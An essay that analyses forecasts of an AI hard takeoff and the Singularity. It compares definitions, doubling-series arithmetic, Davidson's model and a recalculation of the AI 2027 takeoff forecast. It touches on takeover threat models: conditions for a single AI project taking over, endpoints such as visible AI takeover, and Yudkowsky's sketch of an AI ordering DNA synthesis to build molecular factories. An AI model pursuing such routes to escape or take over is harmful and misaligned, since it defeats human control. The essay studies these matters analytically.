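# How much work separates a hard takeoff from the Singularity, and whether forecasts underestimate it

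## What a hard takeoff and the Singularity are

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) that happens too fast for society to respond while it is under way. Most writers say it would take months or less. The Singularity is the end state in many forecasts of such a rise, though people use the word for several different things. Both ideas are decades old, but they have become more pressing because AI now does part of the research that produces new AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision.

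If AI took over the remaining work tomorrow, how many discoveries, experiments, training runs and perhaps factories would still be needed to reach the Singularity? Do forecasts that allow only months or a few years count all of that work? The answers depend a good deal on where the takeoff starts and stops, and writers have defined both points differently.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), an early work on AI safety, defines a hard takeoff as a mind going from human level or below to superintelligence in days or hours. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a hard takeoff as taking perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors. He said a soft takeoff would take years, and that people might not agree on when it began or ended.

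In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, at Oxford, let a fast takeoff run to months. So does *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. A six-month takeoff is therefore "hard" in common usage but "moderate" in Bostrom's.

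The label for a takeoff matters less than what people have time to do during it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the competing terms, reports that Bostrom cares about takeoff speed because a takeoff lasting decades would let governments react and let developers test somewhat stronger systems before building much stronger ones. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law could not respond in time whether the takeoff lasted six days or six months.

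An intelligence explosion could cause a hard takeoff. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chan and colleagues describe it as AI speeding up its own progress so much that advances that would have taken years take months or less.

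Good's argument gives a reason to expect a feedback loop, but leaves open how long each new design takes and whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Ord therefore counts as self-improvement even cases where the gains fizzle out or speed progress up by a modest multiple. Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the hard takeoff view, later suggested that a hard takeoff could happen without self-improvement.

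### Four meanings of the Singularity

Vinge popularized the term "Singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used it to mean a limit of human prediction, the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence brings people to that point. In the 2005 talk, he explained that nothing has to become infinite. By this definition, the Singularity has arrived once such minds are at work, even if the physical world looks unchanged.

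Vinge also called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that speed alone would come close to real superhumanity. He suggested that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would probably not produce any human insight. If he was right, a takeoff that delivers only faster and more numerous copies of good researchers would leave more work to do before the Singularity in this sense.

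In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that human life is irreversibly transformed. Growth rates remain finite, but to people without enhanced minds they look vertical. His Singularity comes later than Vinge's because it involves human biology as well as computers, including much longer lives and a merger of people with their machines. According to the publisher's description of Kurzweil's later book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. The description places the Singularity in 2045, when people can connect their brains directly to AI, some fifteen years after AI exceeds human intelligence.

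In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a vertical asymptote, a date before which the quantity in a growth formula passes every finite level. Some formulas for self-improving AI have one because their growth speeds up steeply enough as ability rises. Ord, who works with such formulas, is not sure that anyone in the field expects real AI to follow one all the way to the asymptote. Some physical or practical limit would slow growth first. So a forecaster whose equation "reaches a singularity" in, say, 2029 still has to name the finite level of ability that matters and give the date when AI would reach it.

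Finally, people use the word for an economy or a physical world that machines have remade. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer an alternative end point for a takeoff along these lines, when AI does almost all economically productive work. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses world output instead of thresholds of ability. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes his definition, in which a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If a laboratory reached superintelligence in a few weeks, Christiano's test would not detect it until economic output changed.

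Confusing these meanings leads to errors. Yudkowsky (2007) complained of people who mash them together, and gave the example of someone who extends the current curve of chip improvement to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong version of Vinge's claim, that nobody could predict what such AI would do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace the old curve.

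### Where the clock stops

Two forecasters could both expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, superintelligence to follow in 2028, and mines, power stations and factories to need another twenty years to catch up. One could still date the Singularity to 2028 and the other to 2048, because they define the word differently.

The twenty-year figure is invented, but such a gap is a serious possibility. Chan and colleagues regard an intelligence explosion as plausible and urgent, yet they concede that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much. Scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time.

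Some endpoints that people forecast may also come before superintelligence. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, listed the different things people mean when they give a date, including the day humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research, visible takeover by AI, the physical death of everyone, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The last matters most to someone who wants to know how long people can still intervene, and a forecast that ignores factories may leave out nothing important for them. The same forecast could omit most of the wait for someone who wants to know when the economy will start doubling every year.

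The start of a takeoff is also hard to define. Tobias Baumann, another writer in the survey of takeoff definitions, objects to using "human-level" AI as the starting point because AI will probably pass humans in some fields long before others. Recent forecasters have partly addressed this objection by defining the start by AI's ability to do particular jobs.

### Milestones, software and hardware

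Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, divide the climb with four milestones.

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, much faster and in many copies.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, again much faster and in many copies. That includes research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.
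- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best human at virtually every cognitive task.

If AI took over all of AI research tomorrow, the world would be at the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland start counting earlier, at the "superhuman coder", when people still choose the experiments, so their total is not comparable with that of a forecaster who starts from full automation. Forecasts also use different names for their milestones. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revision by the group behind *AI 2027*, has an "Automated Coder", and the group now also forecasts a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" that could automate all white-collar work.

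AI moves from one milestone to the next through hardware and software progress. Hardware progress means more or better chips. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more ability out of the same chips. Effective compute measures both together, as the amount of computing a developer would need to get the same result with the methods of a fixed earlier date. If a company gets ten times as many chips and makes its methods ten times as efficient, it has a hundred times the effective compute.

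The two kinds differ in how quickly a gain feeds back into research. A company can use an improved model to develop the next one almost at once, but a better chip design has to be manufactured first. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, says the delay is shortest in the software loop, where it is the time needed to train a new model, and longest in chip production, where it is the time needed to build a factory. For this reason Kokotajlo and Lifland, like Chan and colleagues, concentrate on a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better software with little or no added hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the computing power for training fixed throughout, so their forecast would be too long if extra chips arrived during that period.

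### Work divided by speed

Behind all these forecasts stands one relation. Calendar time is the remaining work divided by the speed at which researchers, human or artificial, get through it. Because the speed changes along the way, the division has to be done piece by piece and the results added up:

$$T = \int_0^W \frac{dw}{s(w)}$$

Here *W* is the total work between the start and the chosen end point, *s(w)* is the speed once an amount *w* of that work is complete, and *T* is the calendar time. Ord uses the same integral for the time an AI takes to reach a given level of ability. Bostrom's version gives the rate at which intelligence improves at a single instant, which equals "optimization power" (the effort going in) divided by "recalcitrance" (the problem's resistance to that effort). Either can change as AI improves, because more capable AI adds effort and the next gain may require more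 or less effort than the last.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the work in human-only years, the time today's researchers would need with fixed hardware and no AI help. They measure speed as a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, researchers using AI make as much progress in one week as they would in five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier at each milestone, then run a simulation in which it rises gradually from one milestone to the next to estimate when each will be reached.

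Kurzweil reasoned in the same way in 2005. A Nobel laureate had told him that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted a hundred years as the amount of work, measured at the pace of the day. But he expected the pace to double every decade, and so arrived at 25 calendar years. (A pace that doubles smoothly gives about 30.)

In a hypothetical project that would take humans ten years without AI, suppose AI does the first half of the work at twice the human pace and the second half at ten times the human pace. The first half would take two and a half years and the second six months, for a total of three years.

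| Assumption | First half (years) | Second half (years) | Extra work (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 2, then 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | none | 3.0 |
| Speed 2, then 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.005 | none | 2.5 |
| Speed 4, then 10 | 1.25 | 0.5 | none | 1.75 |
| Speed 2, then 10, with five forgotten years at speed 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Speed 2, then 10, with five forgotten years at speed 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

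The slow first half takes up most of the time. Making the second half a hundred times faster saves less than six months, while doubling the speed of the first half saves fifteen months. Averaging the two speeds to 6 gives the wrong total, 1.7 years instead of 3. Forecasters with similar pictures of superintelligence can therefore publish very different dates, partly because they disagree slightly about the early stage, when AI help is still modest.

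A forecast can therefore be too short because its makers undercounted the work or because they overestimated how fast it would be done. The last two rows of the table show the effect of undercounting. Leaving out research that would take humans five years makes the forecast six months too short if AI does that research ten times as fast, and five years too short if AI can't speed it up.

Chan and colleagues list some obstacles that add to the work and others that limit the speed. Diminishing returns add to the work, since later discoveries take more effort than earlier ones. Shortages of computing power and data limit the speed, and so do tasks that resist automation. Waiting is harder to classify, because a forecaster could count it either as work that AI cannot speed up or as a limit on the speed. A training run can now take three months or more, and the forecast will be too short if it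 leaves those months out and too long if it counts them both ways.

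## How forecasts before 2025 estimated the remaining work

Early forecasters usually counted the remaining work in doublings of computer speed, because chips had a long, regular record of improvement and machine intelligence had none. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff did the arithmetic four decades ago. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from one machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. He allowed about ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match the computer science community of his day. For the stage after that he wrote two equations:

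$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Here *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. By the first equation, the same budget buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. By the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Combining the equations gives

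$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}$$

Because *c* is squared, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. That date is 4.6 years away if a year's spending would buy a second community at the starting price (*R* = 1), 11.1 years away with a tenth of that spending, and 21.5 years away with a hundredth.

Solomonoff favoured the middle case. He expected the equations to fail before reaching infinity, but thought the research community would very likely become a hundred times larger within the 11 years. His forecast covers about 21 years from the first human-level machine, and nearly half of that passes before the equations begin to apply.

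The equations hold *A* constant, so the twentieth halving of cost takes no more research than the first. Solomonoff knew this was the weak point. Costs had kept falling only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Vinge's 1993 essay does not estimate how much work would remain after the first human-level machine. Vinge expected the difficulty to come before that point, with the machine's software taking "lots of false starts and experimentation". Afterwards he expected a runaway, perhaps "in the blink of an eye". In the extract *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he supported this speed with an analogy. Humans can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and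 he reasoned that machines running such simulations faster still would gain a similar lead over humans.

In 1996 Yudkowsky reduced the feedback loop to a few lines in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Papworth (2005) quotes the opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky assumed that computer speeds double every two years of work. Once AIs running on those computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4 years, and with Yudkowsky's figures for the human brain it gave an end date of 2021. Ord gives the same example and credits it to Solomonoff, although Solomonoff's own version had a four-year doubling and depended on spending. Yudkowsky's series leaves out Solomonoff's first ten years because it begins with enough AIs to do all the research.

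The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the argument does not need speeds to double with each generation of machines. As Ord describes it, a quadratic speed-up is enough. If the first generation takes two years, and the second is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times as fast, and so on, the whole series takes about 3.3 years. If speeds rise only in proportion to the generation's number, the total time grows without limit.

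Kurzweil preferred equations that stay finite at every date. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of computation multiplied by the resources people devote to computation, and that those resources grow exponentially. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially.

### When each doubling takes more research

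Suppose each doubling of speed needs *g* times as much research as the last. Researchers who run on the new computers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes *g*/2 times as long as the one before it. The series then lasts

$$T = 2 + 2\left(\frac{g}{2}\right) + 2\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - g/2} \text{ years}$$

provided *g* is below 2. At *g* = 2 the research gets harder exactly as fast as the researchers speed up, so every doubling takes two years and there is no finite end date. Above 2 the doublings slow down. Nobody needs infinite speed, so the table also gives the time for ten doublings, a speed-up of about a thousand.

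| Research for each doubling, relative to the last (*g*) | Years to a thousandfold speed-up | Years until the series ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1.14 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 16 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | never |
| 2.2 | 32 | never |

Moving *g* from 1.9 to 2 abolishes the mathematical singularity, but delays the thousandfold speed-up by only four years.

For chips, *g* seems to be close to 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 22 times over the period they studied, so *g* is about 1.14, the 22nd root of 18. With that value, the series lasts 4.7 years instead of 4.

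Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, reached nearly the same figure from research spending. In his fit to historical data, computing power per dollar doubles roughly five times each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles. Each doubling of computing power per dollar therefore takes about 1.15 times as much research spending as the one before.

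The early argument ignored the growing difficulty of chip research, but that alone does not refute it. It is more vulnerable to two points from Ord, that chip progress has taken growing amounts of capital as well as labour, and that manufacturers can bring out a new generation only so quickly. A minimum length for each cycle would stop the intervals from shrinking, whatever the value of *g*.

Kurzweil's equations imply *g* = 2, since each doubling of computing speed takes twice as much new knowledge as the last. He seems to have had a similar intuition in conversation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking him in 2001 why his chart showed computing power growing at the same pace even after an ordinary computer matched a billion human brains. Kurzweil suggested that chip design might get harder at the same rate as the designers got smarter. Yudkowsky acknowledged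 that Kurzweil was answering on the spot, but saw no reason for the two rates to match. Intel's research effort had grown exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. For the pace to stay the same, chips would have to become much harder to improve just as AIs started designing them.

### One breakthrough or thousands of small ones

By then, Yudkowsky no longer put much weight on chips. He expected better-designed minds to matter more than faster ones, and progress in design has not followed a trend as regular as Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, and a central dispute was whether better designs come in a few large steps or very many small ones.

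Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that used its improved tools to make better tools until its costs fell so far that it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains.

Robin Hanson argues that organisms and industries progress through "lots of little things", and that people should expect the same of intelligence, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he notes that sudden large advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that stay secret inside one project for long. A takeover by a single AI project would need all three at once. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on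 AI risk* also quotes his observation that the machine learning systems of the time were close to one another in ability.

If he is right, a laboratory that automates its own research has automated the search for only some of the improvements it needs. Other firms will make many of the rest, and the laboratory will have to buy, copy or wait for them. A forecast about one laboratory can easily miss this additional work.

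Hanson still expected rapid change. In a forecast that Yudkowsky quotes, he compared AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which raised the rate of growth. He expected the next such transition to take a few years at most and to leave an economy that doubles every week to month, compared with roughly every fifteen years at present. Neither he nor Yudkowsky expected the work to take centuries, but they disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead and about how much making minds smarter would add beyond making them more numerous.

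Yudkowsky's main reply drew on human evolution. His dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (November 2008) gives a version of it, in which an imaginary sceptic sees how slowly natural selection works and doubts that brains could ever do better. He set out the argument at length in 2013. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of human intelligence. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though they use about a fifth of the body's energy, so the benefits of a larger brain must have continued to outweigh the extra energy it used.

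Yudkowsky accepts that selection for better brains was probably much stronger in the later period, because humans increasingly competed by being clever, but he thinks this could not have offset steeply diminishing returns. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of only about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With a tenth of that advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to almost 9,000 generations. If improvements to the brain had become that small, few of them would have spread.

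This is decent evidence that intelligence did not get drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level, but much weaker evidence about how much research lies above that level. In the AI Impacts conversation, Hanson reads the same history differently and attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest brain improvements. On his account, much of what sets humans apart came from what populations then learned and passed on, which one clever machine would not automatically acquire. Generations of natural selection also cannot be converted into years of laboratory work.

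### Growth without a unit of work

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In a reactor, *k* is the number of neutrons each neutron leads to in the next round. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" with *k* below 1, a "combustion" with *k* slightly above 1, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, and an "explosion" with *k* far above 1.

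A forecaster who knew the exact return on each round of AI improvement still could not give a date without knowing how long a round takes. The growth of a nuclear chain reaction also depends on the time between rounds. In the first reactor, in 1942, *k* (the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before) was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If none had arrived late, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

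The evidence on *k* is mixed. In chess, multiplying a program's computing power by a constant factor adds only a constant number of points to its rating, which looks like a fizzle. Better software raised ratings much more. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program that had about a fifth of the computing power and a rating roughly 500 points higher.

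He expected an AI to improve its own code first and to rent existing computers, because waiting for new chip factories would be a poor investment. A process that gains a tenth of a percent every hour, and can reinvest the gain, beats one that gains a hundredfold every year. (Compounded hourly, a tenth of a percent comes to more than six thousandfold in a year.)

For the physical side, he sketched a short route in which the AI would learn to predict protein structures, email DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within days, and build molecular factories from the results. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but no such factories have followed. Much of the work was evidently in steps he left out.

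Yudkowsky said the climb to superintelligence could take months or years, or days or seconds, a range too wide to be much of a forecast. He was arguing about whether the process could sustain itself, and he said he lacked the data for quantitative predictions.

Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, from *Superintelligence* (2014), has the same gap, because he identifies the two quantities that set the speed but measures neither. The ratio also makes "constant difficulty" easy to misread, since forecasters can count difficulty per unit of intelligence or per doubling and get very different growth curves. If recalcitrance is constant, each extra unit of intelligence takes the same effort, so going from 2 units to 4 takes twice the effort of going from 1 to 2, which is *g* = 2 in the series of doublings. When the AI's own effort rises in step with its intelligence, the result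 is steady exponential growth, with no date at which intelligence becomes infinite. Solomonoff also held difficulty constant, but he counted it per doubling, and his calculation reached infinity in 11 years.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, his term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent, might turn out to be low. A single missing insight could hold back a nearly complete system, which would jump past the human level once somebody found that insight. Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues against expecting such jumps. He reasoned that someone will probably build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. By then, the mediocre AI will have sped up research and made many of the easy improvements.

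Christiano applied similar reasoning to evolution. Natural selection did not favor skill at science or technology in chimpanzees, so the human leap may show what happens when selection starts to reward a new ability. AI companies look for useful abilities from the start. If he is right, the first stage is longer and more eventful than Yudkowsky supposed, and less of the easy work remains when AI takes over all of research.

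### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson estimated the length of a gradual takeoff of this kind. He measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they gave it priority.

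He measured the work in between as an increase in effective compute, and his best guess was a factor of 10,000. The evidence for that figure is thin, as he acknowledged. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which gives a factor of about 100,000. Comparing brain size with intelligence in humans gave a factor of about 100. He considered any factor from 10 up to 100 million plausible.

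Davidson then estimated how long developers would take to cover the distance. They would need 8 years at the pace human investment alone would sustain, about a threefold increase a year. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years, and adding AI's help with research and the wider economy lowered it to 5. When he varied all the uncertain inputs together, the median was about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

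How much AI raises research output depends on how much the tasks still done by humans limit it. If AI automates a share *x* of research tasks, people can move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). If AI also does its own tasks in practically unlimited quantity, Davidson's best guess is that the multiplier is at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

| Share of research tasks automated | Lowest speed-up | Highest speed-up |
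|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The two columns look closest at 20%, where a project spends much of its time. Even there, a change from 1.25 to 2 cuts the wait for the same progress by more than a third.

Davidson's median of 3 years ends at full automation, so it excludes the work left after that point. He wrote that he had mostly focused on the period leading up to AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and his simulation also leaves out training data and the delays in training and deploying new systems. He offered only a best guess of less than a year for the step from full automation to superintelligence. He reasoned that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

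That guess can be checked against his own figures. In his fit, each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so *g* for software is about 1.74, much worse than for chips. Later estimates vary widely. Suppose a tenfold effort cuts the first doubling from a year to about five weeks, and each later doubling again doubles the researchers' speed. A thousandfold gain in efficiency then takes about seven months, which fits the guess if that gain is enough for superintelligence. But for his main model, Davidson assumed a more cautious software doubling every 2.5 years. Starting from that pace, the same gain takes almost a year and a half.

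## Counting the remaining work in years of human research

Davidson only guessed at the time from full automation to superintelligence. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate, piece by piece, how much research that period would require. Their takeoff forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and puts superintelligence about a year later. They estimate that humans would need more than a century to do that year's research. No other estimate of the remaining work is clearer, and they published enough of their reasoning for anyone to redo the calculation.

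Each of Kokotajlo and Lifland's human-only years is a year's work by a whole company. Their projections for 2027 imply a staff of roughly 1,700 researchers. Besides holding the hardware constant, they assume that the staff never grows and that no training run uses more computing power than the one that produced the superhuman coder. The table shows the work between each milestone and the next.

| Gap | Median human-only years | 80% range | Progress multiplier, start to end |
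|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 1.5 to 10 | 5 to 25 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 to 2,000 |

The medians add up to 118 years. The 4 years in the top row excludes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case that step requires no work.

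Kokotajlo and Lifland say the million years at the top of the range in the bottom row is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that software progress on a fixed supply of chips would slow dramatically before AI reached superintelligence. A company in that position would get more chips, so the figure is better read as reflecting a chance that software progress alone would not be enough to reach superintelligence.

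### What a superhuman coder would still lack

The estimate of four years from coder to researcher combines several hypotheses about what the coder still lacks. If the coder lacks no essential skill, then the skills that make a good engineer, such as planning and noticing when one is stuck, also make a good scientist, and the two differ mainly in what they know.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that the coder only needs new kinds of training tasks. These might include predicting the result of an experiment before it runs, or managing a team of other AIs that is trying to replicate a paper. They guess that human engineers would need about two years to build and test them.

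They give another 30% to a case in which the new tasks also require much more computing power than the coder's training did, for example because large teams of AIs have to work on projects that take years of the AIs' own time. Researchers would first have to make training more efficient. In the remaining 30%, the obstacle is scientific. The coder might need too many examples to learn anything new, or its training method might only work where a computer can check the answer, which is possible for most code but not for most research ideas. They allow about five years for each of these harder cases, with a range of 2 to 15.

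These figures are judgements. The estimate for the scientific case rests on the argument that game-playing AI has overcome many similar barriers in the past decade, so this one should take years, not decades. That argument is reasonable but selective, because people remember the barriers that fell more readily than those that remain.

### From a century to about a year

To turn work into calendar time, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially across each gap. Suppose it rises by the same percentage with every further year of work, from *a* at the start of a gap of *W* years to *b* at the end. After *w* years of work its value is *s(w)*, and the integral from the first section gives the time *T*:

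$$s(w) = a\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{w/W}, \qquad T = \int_0^W \frac{dw}{s(w)} = \frac{W\left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{b}\right)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

For the step from coder to researcher, the formula gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 = 0.64 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.40 years. The table compares the formula with the medians from the published simulation. The last column shows how long each gap would take if the multiplier stayed at its starting value.

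| Gap | Years of work | Calendar years, by the formula | Calendar years, published | Calendar years, multiplier never rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| To superintelligence | 95 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Total | 118 | 0.86 | about 1 | 1.94 |

The formula gives slightly high values in the top row because it ignores the 15% chance that there is no gap. Including that chance lowers the median work to about 3.4 years and the time to 0.34. The published median for the total is longer than the sum of the stages' medians because each stage can overrun by far more than it can finish early.

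The step from coder to researcher contains about 3% of the work but takes almost half of the calendar time. The final 95 years' worth of human research takes two months.

A sceptic therefore gains little by disputing the multiplier of 2,000, even though it is the most extravagant figure in the forecast. If AI help stopped growing at 250, the last gap would take 0.38 years instead of 0.16, a difference of less than three months. Disputing the 250 as well has a much larger effect. If AI never became more useful to research than the superhuman AI researcher, with its multiplier of 25, the last two gaps would take 4.6 years and the whole takeoff about 5. That is five times as long as the published takeoff, with every estimate of the work and the multipliers of 5 and 25 left unchanged.

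### How the first gap sets the rest

Nobody has built a mind far better than the best human researcher, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from the human range to estimate how hard that would be. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median. They measure this distance in multiples, so if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's.

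They then assume that each doubling of all the research ever done multiplies the value of an AI's labour by the same factor. Under that assumption, knowing how much research it takes to get from a median researcher to the best one is enough to calculate how much it takes to go twice as far.

The calculation starts when AI matches the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about 10 years of research, measured at the 2025 pace, will have been done by then, though they call this a quick estimate. Their median for the step from there to a superhuman AI researcher is 5 years, which raises the total to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. This step is a little longer than the 4 years they estimate between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, because they expect AI to match the median researcher slightly before it becomes a superhuman coder.

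To go twice as far, the total has to grow by that factor twice more:

$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 = 18.75$$

This is the 19 years in the forecast. Superintelligence is then about one and a half times as far again. Matching the superintelligent AI researcher's lead across a whole profession, not just one company, takes a bit less than another jump of the same size, and extending the lead from AI research to every other cognitive task takes about half a jump. They raised the resulting 1.25 jumps to 1.5 to allow for changing returns. One and a half jumps means growing the total by 1.5 another three times:

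$$33.75 \times 1.5^3 - 33.75 \approx 80$$

The published median is 95 because the simulation also varies the number of jumps, from 0.3 to 7.5.

If the step from median to best researcher takes 10 years instead of 5, the total doubles from 10 years to 20. The gap to a superintelligent AI researcher then becomes 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years, and the gap to superintelligence becomes 80 × 2³ − 80 = 560 years. The five extra years in the early step add hundreds of years to the later gaps.

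If the step multiplies the total by *k*, the total is 10*k* at the superhuman AI researcher, 10*k*³ at the superintelligent AI researcher and 10*k*⁶ at superintelligence. If the estimate of *k* is off by some factor, the final total is off by that factor to the sixth power.

Faster AI shrinks this difference but doesn't remove it. The next table converts the work to calendar time using the same multipliers as before. Holding them fixed makes sense because each multiplier corresponds to a level of ability, regardless of how long researchers took to reach it. The top and bottom rows are the ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the step.

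| Median to best researcher (years of work) | Gap to superintelligent AI researcher (years of work) | Gap to superintelligence (years of work) | Calendar time for both gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 16 days |
| 5 | 19 | 80 | 5 months |
| 10 | 60 | 560 | 1.9 years |
| 25 | 394 | 18,000 | 36 years |

A 25-fold range in one early estimate thus becomes an 800-fold range in the time from full automation of AI research to superintelligence. The published ranges have the same origin. Steps of 1 and 25 years give gaps of 2.3 and 394 years to a superintelligent AI researcher, almost exactly the 2.3 to 380 in the forecast. (The forecast gives the upper end of the calendar time for this gap as 56 years. By the formula, 380 years of work take 5.9 years, and the published date range for this milestone ends in 2034, so 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6.)

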